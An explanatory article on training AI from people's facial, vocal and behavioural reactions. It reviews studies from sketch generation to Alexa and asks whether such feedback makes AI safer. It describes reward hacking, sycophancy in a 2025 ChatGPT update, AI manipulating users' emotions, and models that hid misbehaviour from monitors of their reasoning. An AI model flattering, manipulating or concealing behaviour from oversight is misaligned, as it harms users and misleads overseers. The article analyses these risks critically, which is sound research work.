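# Training AI on human social and emotional reactions, and what it does for safety

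## What socially grounded feedback is

Socially grounded feedback is a training signal that comes from how people react to an AI system while interacting with it. The reaction might be a smile, a sigh, a thumbs-up or a decision to leave. For example, someone asks a smart speaker for one song, gets another, and asks again in an irritated voice. An ordinary speaker makes no use of the irritation, but software could rate the tone of the second request and, if it was irritated, penalize whatever the speaker had just done. With enough of this feedback, the speaker should play the wrong song less often, without anyone writing a rule about songs or filling in a survey. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example to support a larger claim about safety.

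Does training of this kind make a system safer, by stopping it from doing harm that its designers never thought to forbid? And what else does the training teach it? The speaker receives fewer penalties if it plays the right songs, but also if the user gives up asking for music or if its apologies are charming enough that users don't stay annoyed.

### Rewards, policies and proxies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to get higher rewards in future. Points in a video game are a familiar example of a reward. The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do or say in a given situation. A waiter's policy might be to walk over when a diner closes the menu. A chatbot's policy is the model itself, which takes in a conversation and produces a reply.

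Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, state the goal in the standard way: find the policy that makes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

as large as possible. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A person's welfare matters to this sum only in so far as somebody has managed to get it into $r_t$.

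That is hard for things like tact or humour, which nobody knows how to write down as a formula. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would react to an output, and use its predictions as the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model against a reward model fitted to people's judgements. These judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person sees two replies and picks the better one. *Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on building an AI companion, describes the reward model's output as a single number standing for human preference, and points out that this is awkward because one user may find a reply warm while another finds it intrusive.

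A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, a restaurant owner who wants diners to enjoy their food might count clean plates. Reward hacking is raising the reward in ways that do not serve what it was meant to measure, as when the kitchen gets more clean plates by serving smaller portions. In socially grounded feedback, the proxy is something like smiling, and what matters is whether the AI has served the person well.

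Feedback can be explicit or implicit. People give explicit feedback on purpose, as a judgement. Implicit feedback is what a system or its developers infer from behaviour that the person did not mean as a judgement. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a household robot. Its owner might give explicit feedback by rating its cleaning from 1 to 5 in an app, or implicit feedback by grimacing while watching it or quietly cleaning the table again once it has gone. A rating can serve as the reward more or less as it stands, but a statistical model has to turn a grimace into a number, and that model can be wrong. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), explicit feedback is easiest to learn from, while implicit feedback is often much more plentiful and may carry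 finer detail about what people want.

The line between explicit and implicit feedback is blurry in practice. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system Amazon engineers built to learn from how customers talk to Alexa, the company's voice assistant. The paper classifies a customer's "stop" as explicit feedback. But someone who says "stop" wants the music to stop. It seems more natural to call that an instruction, which becomes implicit feedback when the engineers decide to treat it as a sign of failure.

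### From the person to the model and back

However the feedback arrives, it travels round the same loop:

1. Something happens to a person. The wrong song plays.
2. The person feels something about it.
3. The person shows something, such as an irritated tone.
4. A sensor or a button records what the person showed.
5. Software computes a reward from the record.
6. Training changes the policy so as to raise the reward.
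7. The changed policy affects what happens to the person next.

A gap can open at each link, and the gaps have different causes.

A harmful event does not always cause a bad feeling at the time. A user who receives confident but wrong advice about a pension goes away reassured and reacts favourably. Even small errors can pass unnoticed for a while. Cuadra, Lee and colleagues (2021) observed in *Look at Me When I Talk to You* that Alexa states its mistakes as firmly as its correct answers, so people take longer to realise that something has gone wrong. OpenAI met this problem of delay at a much larger scale in April 2025, after it updated the model behind ChatGPT. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

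Other harm falls on people outside the feedback loop. If an assistant drafts a misleading letter to a tenant, the landlord who asked for it may be delighted, but the system never records the tenant's reaction. People nearby can also be harmed. Cui and colleagues imagine a robot in a busy hospital corridor and a person who knows that it adapts to reactions. That person could fake reactions to steer the robot at the expense of everyone else in the corridor.

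People can also feel an emotion without showing it, and faces seem to reveal emotions only partly. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the facial movements popularly associated with an emotion in about 19% of the events meant to evoke it. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 produced the eye-crinkling "Duchenne" smile that many people take as the mark of real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with somebody at the time.

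Complaints are rare as well. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) reports 632 errors from a month in which older adults used a voice assistant at home. Apart from interruptions and plain contradictions, the participants made negative comments to the device only 10 times, but they tried to recover from 65% of the errors, for instance by repeating or rephrasing the request. A system that detected repeated requests would have caught many of these errors, while one that detected only annoyance would have missed nearly all of them. Whether people seem to hide their reactions therefore depends a lot on which reactions the designers choose to record.

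People also show emotions they do not feel. Hoque and Picard (2011), in *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, gave 27 graduate students a web form that kept rejecting their entries, told them falsely that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished it in under two minutes, and then gave them nearly impossible puzzles. Three students saw through the trick. Of the rest, close to 90% smiled while they were frustrated, although they reported being very frustrated. When a different group acted out frustration on request, close to 90% did not smile. The sample was small and came from one university, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but a system that took every smile for satisfaction would have judged most of the frustrated students satisfied. Scowls are also an unreliable sign of anger. In a summary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019), Barrett says that people scowl about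 a quarter of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating.

Sometimes a person's feeling is real but is caused by something other than the AI's output. Jaques and colleagues recorded people's faces by webcam as they looked at computer-generated sketches. One viewer smiled broadly at a scribble, and the researchers noticed that some viewers were smiling at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own face on the screen.

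Recording a reaction adds errors. Cuadra and colleagues filmed 21 people asking Alexa questions, removed the sound, and had online workers judge from the face alone whether each person had got what they wanted. The workers were right in 52.5% of 2,875 judgements, less than the roughly 56.5% they would have scored by answering "yes" every time. It is hard to tell from video whether someone is frowning at the wrong song or at a bad smell in the room. A reaction also doesn't always have a single meaning. A German participant asked for the weather in Dortmund, was pleased when Alexa got the city right, and was displeased a fraction of a second later when the temperature came in Fahrenheit. The video was low-resolution, and sound or longer clips might well have helped the workers.

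Next, someone has to decide how to turn the record into a reward, and above all how to score silence. The Alexa system that Ponnusamy and colleagues describe learns to rewrite requests that tend to fail. If many customers say "play maj and dragons", get nowhere, and then say "play imagine dragons", the system learns to substitute the second request for the first. To do this, it sorts conversations into failures and successes. A conversation fails if the customer ends it with "stop" or walks away after Alexa could not handle the request, and every other conversation succeeds. In tests on real customers, the system cut the rate of defective responses by more than 30%. But if a customer gets the wrong song and doesn't complain, the system counts the conversation as a success. Timing also causes errors at this step. People may react well after an event, or just before one they see coming, so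 the system can penalize the wrong action.

The problem at the link from reward to policy is reward hacking. Training favours whatever raises the reward, whether or not it fixes the fault that annoyed people. If the speaker gets fewer irritated replies by announcing "Playing your song now" before it has found the song, training will favour the announcement.

The last link closes the loop, so later reactions come from people who have already been using the system. Jaques and colleagues found that reactions drifted even within a single session. The more sketches people had seen, the more sadness and the less concentration their faces showed, regardless of how good the current sketch was. A system may also contribute to this drift. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) counts it as reward hacking when an AI system nudges users towards preferences that are easier to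 satisfy. It uses the term "social reward hacking" for using social and emotional cues to shape users' preferences and perceptions in ways that raise the reward but harm their longer-term well-being. The paper suggests that this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

### Reward, evidence or alarm

How much harm these gaps do depends on how developers use the reaction. They can use it as the reward itself, as with the irritated voice and the speaker. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers decoded people's brain responses and used them directly as rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects around obstacles. The arm did much better than one trained only on sparse rewards, and about as well as one trained on dense rewards that the researchers had designed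 to guide it throughout the task. This method lets a person give steady guidance just by watching, but it also rewards the policy for anything that produces the signal. If the signal is a smile, for example, and people smile when they are frustrated, the policy is rewarded for frustrating them.

A reaction can instead serve as evidence about what the person wants. Cui and colleagues tried this with a simulated taxi that drove around a grid. Picking up a passenger earned 6 points, hitting a roadblock cost 1, and hitting a parked car cost 5, but the program that drove the taxi did not know which object was worth what. It kept a probability for each possible ranking of the three and revised the probabilities as a person watched and reacted:

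$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

Here $m$ is a candidate ranking, $q$ is an event such as a collision, and $x$ is the reaction on the observer's face. The taxi then followed a policy suited to the most probable ranking. With 10 new observers, the taxi did better than random driving in 9 sessions, and in 7 the program ended up giving the highest probability to rankings that lead to the best behaviour. The researchers call this moderate support. A smile changes the program's estimate of which object the observer wants the taxi to reach, but points come only from the objects.

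That removes much of the incentive to manufacture smiles, provided the model of what smiles mean is right. If it is wrong, the system will confidently pursue the wrong goal. Evidence about people can also be used for purposes that are not theirs. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could record people's reactions to political messages without consent and use them to make the messages more persuasive. RLHF falls somewhere in between. Developers use people's judgements as evidence when fitting the reward model, but the policy is then trained to increase that model's output as it would any other reward.

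The remaining use is to alert human overseers. The reaction goes to people who can investigate, and no training step depends on it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports evidence that emotional cues in conversations can be useful signals of how users are faring, which gives some reason to think such alerts could work. Problems can still go unnoticed, for all the reasons that make reactions hard to read, and overseers can ignore the alerts they get. Reactions can also come to act as a reward, though more slowly than in training. If a company tests several versions of a model and releases the one that draws the fewest unhappy reactions, it is selecting against such reactions, much as a training algorithm would.

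Something similar happened with the ChatGPT update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as an extra reward, and also used aggregate thumbs ratings, among other measures, to judge new models in trials with a small number of users. Trials judged this way are likely to miss the same problems that the training misses. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode from deeplearning.ai, says that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that good ratings in the trials persuaded OpenAI to release it anyway. The company withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become fawning.

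## The argument that responding to people's reactions makes AI safer

Users' complaints got the flawed ChatGPT update withdrawn, and the safety argument for socially grounded feedback starts from corrections like this one. If developers trained the system itself to respond to such reactions, it might correct many unforeseen faults before a company withdrew the update.

### The proponents' versions

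Jaques and colleagues make this argument as part of a wider proposal about motivation. Other researchers had given agents built-in drives, such as curiosity, hoping to help them learn across many tasks. Jaques and colleagues want to add a drive for positive social interaction, so that an agent would read faces, body language and tone, and favour whatever seemed to please people. They expect such an agent to learn more about what matters to people, and conclude that it "will be less likely to take actions against human interest".

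This claim is modest, since it only compares this agent with one that ignores reactions. The paper has little more than a sentence on it and does not test it. In the paper's experiment, facial feedback improved a program's sketches, a task in which the program could not do anyone much harm.

Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, gives a fuller defence. Kingsford argues that designers have to optimize proxies because they cannot observe human values directly. People cannot observe each other's values either, but by inferring them from outward signs, they have built stable societies in which individuals give up immediate benefits for one another. Kingsford takes this as a hint that visible emotion is a good enough foundation for cooperation, and proposes using it as a check on agents trained for other purposes. At random intervals, people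 would see what the agent's current policy does during an ordinary interaction with it. Software would score their faces and voices, and the agent would receive a large penalty if they were displeased. The agent would keep its original reward, with the penalty steering it away from its worst extremes. Kingsford leaves testing whether this would work to later research.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, start from a worry that RLHF limits agents' capabilities. An expert typically judges advice before anybody has acted on it, so the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment itself, such as a resting heart rate or an exam result. People are part of the environment too. Someone who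 has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence about the recipe than an expert's opinion from reading it.

No single signal of this kind would make a good goal for a general-purpose assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns from a reward that combines several grounded signals. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the combination. They suggest a neural network for the combining and give no formula, but a weighted sum shows the idea:

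$$r_w = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_n g_n$$

Here each $g$ is a grounded signal and each $w$ is its weight. The lower level trains the policy to raise $r_w$, and the upper level changes the weights to raise the user's satisfaction. Suppose a user asks for help getting fit, and the reward combines steps, sleep and heart rate. The agent recommends more and more walking until the user's knee hurts and they complain. The upper level then gives steps less weight, and the agent trains on the new reward. Because the fitness tracker supplies reward all day, occasional feedback from the user can guide a lot of learning.

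In this scheme, the agent gets no lower-level reward for charming its user. But the upper level keeps whichever weights lead users to report satisfaction, whatever caused it. Silver and Sutton themselves note that one can view the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective. So the incentive to please the user remains at the upper level, where it probably acts more slowly.

Silver and Sutton expect an agent of this kind to notice when it causes concern or distress, and to change its behaviour. They also expect trial and error to correct many bad reward functions. Their example is the paperclip maximizer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that uses up the whole world to make as many paperclips as possible. They suggest that signs of human concern could lead to a change of reward well before that point. They compare this to how people set each other goals and revise them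 when somebody games the system. They add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Silver returned to the paperclip example in a Google DeepMind podcast episode, *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025). Steven Byrnes transcribes the passage in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Silver imagines a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being and which understands people's signals of distress and happiness. Once its paperclips began to distress people, it would switch to a different combination of rewards. He says he does not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

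The example assumes a system that already has human well-being as its overall goal, so it is no surprise that the system stops when people are distressed. The hard question is whether training on signals of well-being would produce that goal. Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objects that a powerful agent could instead force people to give happier signals.

Companies that work with vocal and facial expression have commercial reasons to train on it, whatever they think about safety. Hume AI, for example, builds data and evaluation tools for emotionally intelligent voice AI. According to Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, the company uses "reinforcement learning from human expression" to tune a model's output towards the qualities people prefer in a human voice. Hume AI states on its About page that algorithms should be guided by our emotions if they are to serve our preferences. This comes close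 to the safety argument, but it is an argument for better service, and the page does not connect it with preventing harm.

*Measuring Well-being*, from the company's companion nonprofit, the Hume Initiative, goes further. It argues that as AI gets smarter, it becomes more important that AI learns to reach its objectives in ways that are aligned with human well-being. This is a good reason to measure well-being, but it is a weaker claim than saying that training on people's expressions makes a system safe. The nonprofit's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* also warns that algorithms able to interpret emotional behaviour could reinforce unhealthy temptations when people are most vulnerable to them.

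An earlier version of Hume AI's About page lists informed consent among the company's principles. Kingsford, by contrast, wants the people who judge the agent not to know that they are judging it, because otherwise their reactions would stop being natural. A developer who asks for consent tells people that their reactions will be used, which gives them the chance to perform.

### The argument as four premises

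None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. Put together, their versions come to roughly this:

1. People's reactions carry information about harm that the designers left out of the reward.
2. Training on reactions makes the agent seek good ones and avoid bad ones.
3. Ordinarily, the way to get good reactions is to treat people well.
4. Reactions keep arriving after deployment, so an agent that starts to do harm will get bad reactions and change course.

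If all four hold, an agent trained in this way is less likely to do harm that nobody thought to forbid.

There is some evidence for the first premise. Kingsford collected 437 ten-second clips of people interacting, each with a human label for how much a robot should be rewarded for causing the scene. Software then computed a reward for each clip from faces and voices. These rewards had a correlation of 0.49 with the labels, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in them. The software was better at telling good scenes from bad ones than at recognising neutral ones. Among the neutral scenes, it gave one of the lowest scores to a clip of Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, speaking without any particular emotion. The labels also came from people watching the clips, so the test can show agreement with onlookers but not whether the people on screen were better off. The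 premise fails altogether when the victims have not noticed the harm, as with the confident but wrong pension advice.

Training on reactions will generally make behaviour that drew good reactions more common, as the second premise says. How much protection this gives depends on what else the agent receives reward for. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse an agent that has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. One kind of policy that they study gives each objective a fixed weight. In a simple case, such a policy chooses the task with probability

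$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aT - bC)}}$$

where $T$ is the value of completing the task, $C$ is the value of good conduct, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights. With both weights at 1 and $C$ at 5, the agent breaks the rule about 12% of the time for a task worth 3, and more than 99% of the time for a task worth 10. A penalty for distressing people can therefore work while the stakes are low and fail when they are high. This is a danger for Kingsford's scheme, however large the penalty, if the original reward can grow without limit. The two-level scheme is better placed, because the user's feedback can change the weights themselves.

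The word "ordinarily" matters in the third premise because exercise and honest criticism hurt but often leave people better off. Kingsford answers that unpleasant feelings are useful only in so far as they lead to better feelings later, so an agent that maximizes the sum of future rewards should still recommend exercise. Whether it does depends on how much it discounts the future. Suppose a workout causes 5 points of discomfort today and adds 1 point of good mood on each of the next 30 days. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 per day, the later benefit is worth about 25.8 points, which outweighs the discomfort. With $\gamma$ at 0.8, the benefit is worth only about 4.0 points, and the agent does better by not recommending the workout. The learning algorithm also has to trace a good mood on day 20 back to the workout, and Kingsford leaves open how far it can do this unaided.

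The argument also requires that treating people well be the easiest way to get good reactions. This is more or less true of a speaker that can do little except choose songs, but a chatbot that talks with someone every day has many other ways to affect how that person feels. Kingsford admits that an agent might learn to keep surprising people or to provoke nervous laughter, and suggests training a second agent to look for behaviour that scores well on the computed reward but badly with human judges. There is also a tension with the first premise, because getting better at reading people gives a system more information about harm but would also help it manipulate their feelings.

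The ability to correct an agent after deployment is probably the most attractive part of the argument, because no designer can test for everything in advance. But correction works only if the agent is still learning when the harm appears and there is time to undo it. In the paperclip case, people must become distressed while the factory is still small enough to stop. Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting on their own over long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

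Continued learning can also undo good behaviour. Brennan and colleagues use "socialization" to mean the process by which an agent learns, from rewards that people give, how to weigh a task against a rule. In their model, later training that rewards only the task gradually reverses this learning. The more experience of human rewards an agent has had, the more task-only training the reversal takes. But violations can appear well before the reversal is complete, and it happens more easily in an agent with limited memory. Where a single violation would be disastrous, they see a case for a built-in prohibition that later experience cannot change, even if the prohibition turns out to be a mistake. They illustrate the role of memory and training targets with experiments on small neural networks, but do not claim that deployed language models work in the same way.

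The argument is strongest where the effects of an action are immediate and visible, the people affected are present, and the agent has little influence over how they react. If a robot that hands tools to a mechanic moves too fast, the mechanic flinches at once, and the robot can do little about the flinch except slow down. The argument is much weaker for a paperclip factory. The first people to suffer might live beside an iron mine on another continent, and their distress would have to reach the system before it could make any difference.

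Kingsford does consider how to combine the reactions of a whole population, and proposes to maximize

$$R' = \sum_i f(R_i)$$

where $R_i$ adds up person $i$'s rewards over time, and $f$ is a curve for society to choose. It might, for instance, give more weight to relieving misery than to pleasing people who are already content. This would stop a system from buying one user's delight with many other people's misery, provided it had readings from all of them. Someone whom no camera or microphone reaches has no $R_i$, and so has no influence on the total.

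### Norms in place of one user's pleasure

Kingsford credits the stability of human societies largely to people's ability to read each other's feelings. Gillian Hadfield, an economist who has also taught law for decades, explains it differently in *Alignment is social* (2025). She argues that human groups hold together because their members share judgements about which behaviour is acceptable and punish violations even when they are not the victims. She uses the word "institutions" for the processes that produce these judgements, from conversation round a fire to courts. She thinks developers who try to align AI with individual preferences, or with an average of them, have misunderstood how people come to behave well.

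Hadfield illustrates this with a robot trained to carry boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its training didn't cover vases. A worker paid by the box would walk round the vase, expecting that if they broke it, the employer might deduct the damage from their pay and everyone else would think them an idiot. A robot that learned only from reactions might have to break a vase before it learned that people disapprove. Hadfield wants AI systems to predict how people will judge an action before they take it, even in communities whose rules they haven't encountered. She calls this ability normative competence.

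The talk's abstract, *Alignment is social* (from ICML, a large machine-learning conference), also proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in social debate, and having juries of people oversee what models do. Hadfield's own experiments were still under way when she spoke. In one, an agent built on a language model joins an established group with instructions to pay attention to what the others punish, and her lab tests whether it detects the group's rules better than an agent without those instructions.

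*Rethinking AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper at the same conference a year later, attributes both false statements and harmful conduct by AI to what it calls "feedback collapse", in which developers reduce complex values to fixed scores that diverge from what is true and right as circumstances change. The paper proposes Social Reinforcement Learning, in which agents would learn in social environments where peers criticize them, they have reputations to lose, and others observe and sanction their behaviour.

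These proposals differ from the earlier ones in whose reactions count. In the example of the misleading letter to a tenant, the landlord's delight would no longer be enough to make the letter a good one. An assistant that learns from shared norms could also learn from the tenant's complaint, an onlooker's disapproval, or a jury's ruling against the letter.

This partly addresses the problems of absent people and passing moods, but it does not fully solve the problem of models learning to please, because they are still rewarded for approval, now from a jury or a circle of critics. If developers reward a model for justifications that do well in debate, training will favour persuasive ones, whether or not they describe what led to the behaviour. Hadfield draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people's first justifications tend to be self-serving and that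 criticism from others improves them. For AI, much then depends on how much the critics can see. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which researchers penalized models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it.

Critics can also be wrong together. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that RLHF treats errors in human feedback as independent noise around the truth, whereas in real social settings the errors can be systematic. Suppose that each of $n$ judges reports the true value of an answer plus an independent error, typically of size $\sigma$, plus a bias $b$ that all the judges share, such as a liking for flattery. The average of their reports then misses the truth by roughly

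$$b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging the judgments of a hundred judges cuts their independent error to a tenth but does not reduce the bias they share. The paper concludes that the alignment problem shifts from learning a reward to "judging the judges".

Agents that evolve under such judges would pick up the bias. Brennan and colleagues model a population of copies of one agent, all facing the same situation, in which only the copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. Say that the environment rewards completing the task 80% of the time and rewards good conduct the rest of the time. If a share $p$ of the copies go for the task, the population's long-run growth depends on

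$$0.8 \ln p + 0.2 \ln (1 - p)$$

which is largest when $p$ is 0.8. Populations that match what the environment rewards therefore outgrow all others. By the same arithmetic, judges who reward flattery 30% of the time would favour a population that flatters 30% of the time. Brennan and colleagues warn in general terms that a badly designed or manipulated environment can socialize an agent towards bad conduct as effectively as a well-designed one can towards good conduct.

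Hadfield's juries offer some protection here, because the jurors are twelve ordinary people picked at random, whom the model has not been flattering. They could also hear from the tenant who received the letter. One listener at her talk worried that, in the longer run, institutions that rely on AI agents might drift away from the people they are supposed to serve. Hadfield replied that AI can follow human institutions without taking part in them as a judge, juror or voter. But she agreed that artificial entities can reshape institutions, and gave the example of American corporations, which have gained free speech rights and now influence politics through campaign finance.

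## How facial expressions and other reactions become a training signal

Before a system can learn from a reaction, software has to turn the reaction into a number. Researchers tried several ways of doing this between 2018 and 2020, with models far weaker than today's chatbots. Even with better models, developers still have to decide which reactions count as good and work out what caused each reaction.

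### Drawings and smiles

Jaques and colleagues built their 2018 experiment on Sketch RNN, a program that had learned to draw animals and everyday objects from a large collection of people's doodles. Sketch RNN can compress a drawing into a code of 128 numbers, and it can turn a code back into a drawing, stroke by stroke. The researchers could therefore leave the drawing program alone and search for codes that people would enjoy. They went about it like this:

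1. A web app showed people drawings and filmed their faces by webcam.
2. A neural network that already knew common facial expressions scored how strongly each face showed amusement, contentment, surprise, sadness and concentration.
3. The software compared each score with that viewer's average, because some people look sad or amused even at rest.
4. A second network, the discriminator, learned to predict the adjusted scores from a drawing's code.
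5. A third network, the generator, learned to shift a random code towards one with a better predicted reaction. Sketch RNN then drew the shifted code.

In symbols, the discriminator turns a code $z$ into a predicted reaction $D(z)$, and the generator turns $z$ into a new code $z'$. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

$$-\log D(z')$$

which gets smaller as the predicted reaction gets better. The discriminator does the job that a reward model does in RLHF. No viewer takes part in the generator's training, so if the discriminator is wrong about what people enjoy, training will push the drawings towards the mistake.

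To decide which expressions to encourage, the researchers ran a pilot in which 7 people viewed 30 sketches and rated their quality. Contentment had a correlation of 0.58 with rated quality, amusement 0.55, sadness −0.41 and concentration −0.58, so the researchers trained the generator to increase the first two and reduce the others. Treating concentration as a bad sign makes sense for doodles, where a frown may mean that the viewer can't tell what the drawing shows, but it would make much less sense for a maths lesson.

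The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. The correlation here was 0.58, and its square is about 0.34, so contentment accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. That estimate is uncertain because there were only 30 sketches. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.28 to 0.78, so the share could be between about 8% and 60%.

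The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained the discriminator and generator on those reactions. They tested the result double-blind, with drawings from the old and new versions in random order. In the first test, with 76 people and 536 sketches, all the expression measures moved in the intended direction, but only amusement and sadness changed significantly, and neither by a wide margin. In the second test, 79 people chose between pairs of drawings. They preferred the new version 2,843 times (about 62% of the choices) and the unmodified Sketch RNN 1,770 times. The researchers' significance test overstates the certainty because it treats every choice as independent, although each person made dozens. The lead is still large, and people's direct choices are stronger evidence of which drawings they liked than their facial expressions are.

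The paper reports that the signal was noisy. People sometimes smiled for reasons unrelated to the drawing, and their expressions drifted over a session. Because of this drift, a sketch shown late would tend to score worse on sadness and better on concentration than the same sketch shown early. The effects were small, with correlations of 0.25 and −0.16, and the tests showed sketches in random order, so the drift did not favour either version. A deployed system that people use for months would not have this safeguard.

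After training, the program drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers, which may or may not be better drawing. A clear face and whiskers make a cat easier to recognize, and the program's rhinoceroses also improved, from shapes that were often no better than scribbles to something like the animal. But people tend to smile back at smiling faces, and a grin doesn't make a picture of a cat more accurate. The paper gives a single preference total for all the drawings, so we can't tell whether people were responding to better drawing or to the smiles. Having people choose between equally detailed cats, some grinning and some not, would help separate the two.

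This hardly matters for a doodle, since its purpose is to make people smile, but it matters more for the researchers' safety claim. A household robot that learned to display a smiling face might get more smiles without doing its work any better.

### Reactions from people with money at stake

Cui and colleagues' EMPATHIC experiment ended with the simulated taxi learning from live reactions, but they first had to train software to interpret faces. Rather than deciding in advance what a smile meant, they gave observers a financial stake in how the taxi did, so that they would know what the observers wanted. Each of 17 people, mostly computer science students, started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to hire the taxi for each of three rounds, and gained or lost chips according to its score. The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave the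 observers plenty to react to. The researchers told the observers that they were recording reactions for research, but did not mention using them to teach the taxi.

A neural network then learned to use a few seconds of head movements and facial muscle activity to predict how many points the taxi had just gained or lost. The network received no information about what the taxi was doing, which makes the task harder but lets the same network interpret reactions to a different machine.

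The paper's six authors also tried the task themselves. They watched the recordings with the objects in the game disguised, and tried to rank the three kinds of object from the observers' faces alone. The paper scores the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guesses and −1 for a reversed one. With no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is

$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

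The authors averaged 0.21, which means they got about 60% of pairs right. The best scored 0.57, or 78%, and was the only one to beat chance convincingly. One did worse than chance. The faces contained information, but most of the authors could barely use it, even though they had designed the experiment.

The network beat chance on rounds held out of training, although these came from the same 17 people. The researchers then tried it on a robot arm that sorted objects and was supposed to put only aluminium cans in the recycling bin. They used reactions from 14 of the observers to rank eight of the arm's movements from best to worst, and this ranking had a $\tau$ of 0.70 with the true one. This is good evidence that reactions mean roughly similar things across tasks. But the ranking pooled the reactions of all 14 observers, and a robot in someone's kitchen may have only one person's reactions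 to learn from.

Cui and colleagues also labelled the observers' gestures by hand and found that nods tended to follow good events and frowns tended to follow bad ones, typically about a second and a half later. Many of the gestures were smiles, but these were not strongly associated with either kind of event. Several earlier systems had counted smiles as positive feedback, which would have worked badly here.

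The gestures also did little to distinguish a loss of 1 point from a loss of 5. This is a problem for safety because a system that can detect that something bad has happened, but not how bad it was, may accept a serious harm to avoid two or three trivial ones.

### Telling people that their faces count

People who train a machine by pressing buttons press them often at first and then lose interest. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) investigated whether facial expressions could supply the missing feedback. They used TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns to predict the key presses and chooses the action it expects to be rated best. In this study, it considered only immediate feedback (a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0).

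At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes using key presses to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers had usable data from 498 of them. They told some visitors that the agent would also learn from their faces, and that they should look happy or sad to match their key presses. In fact, only the key presses trained the agent. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared their agent with those of relatives or friends in the same room.

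The researchers then trained a neural network to predict whether each key press was positive or negative, using two seconds of video around the press. They tested it on people whose videos were not in the training data. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| | Told that only key presses count | Told that faces count too |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

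Visitors who thought their facial expressions counted moved their faces more, especially around the mouth, and Li and colleagues conclude that they were exaggerating. This is relevant to Kingsford's wish to keep people from knowing that they are judging an agent. Here the exaggeration made faces easier to read because the visitors meant what they expressed, but someone who wanted to mislead the agent could have exaggerated a false reaction just as easily.

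The leaderboard made a larger difference than the instruction about faces. Perhaps people's faces are easier to read when they care about the outcome. If so, a system that learns from reactions would get better information from excited users than from bored ones.

To see whether an agent could learn from faces alone, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded games and replaced each key press with the network's prediction. In the three groups with lower accuracy, the agent did only a little better than one trained on random feedback. In the group with the highest accuracy, it reached around 10 points, compared with around 20 for an agent that received the correct positive or negative signal every time. Predictions that were right 73% of the time were therefore nearly useless for training, at least with this game and method. The replay also made the task easier, because the network only had to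 interpret faces at moments when somebody had pressed a key and never had to detect that a person was reacting to the game.

### Mood and laughter in chat

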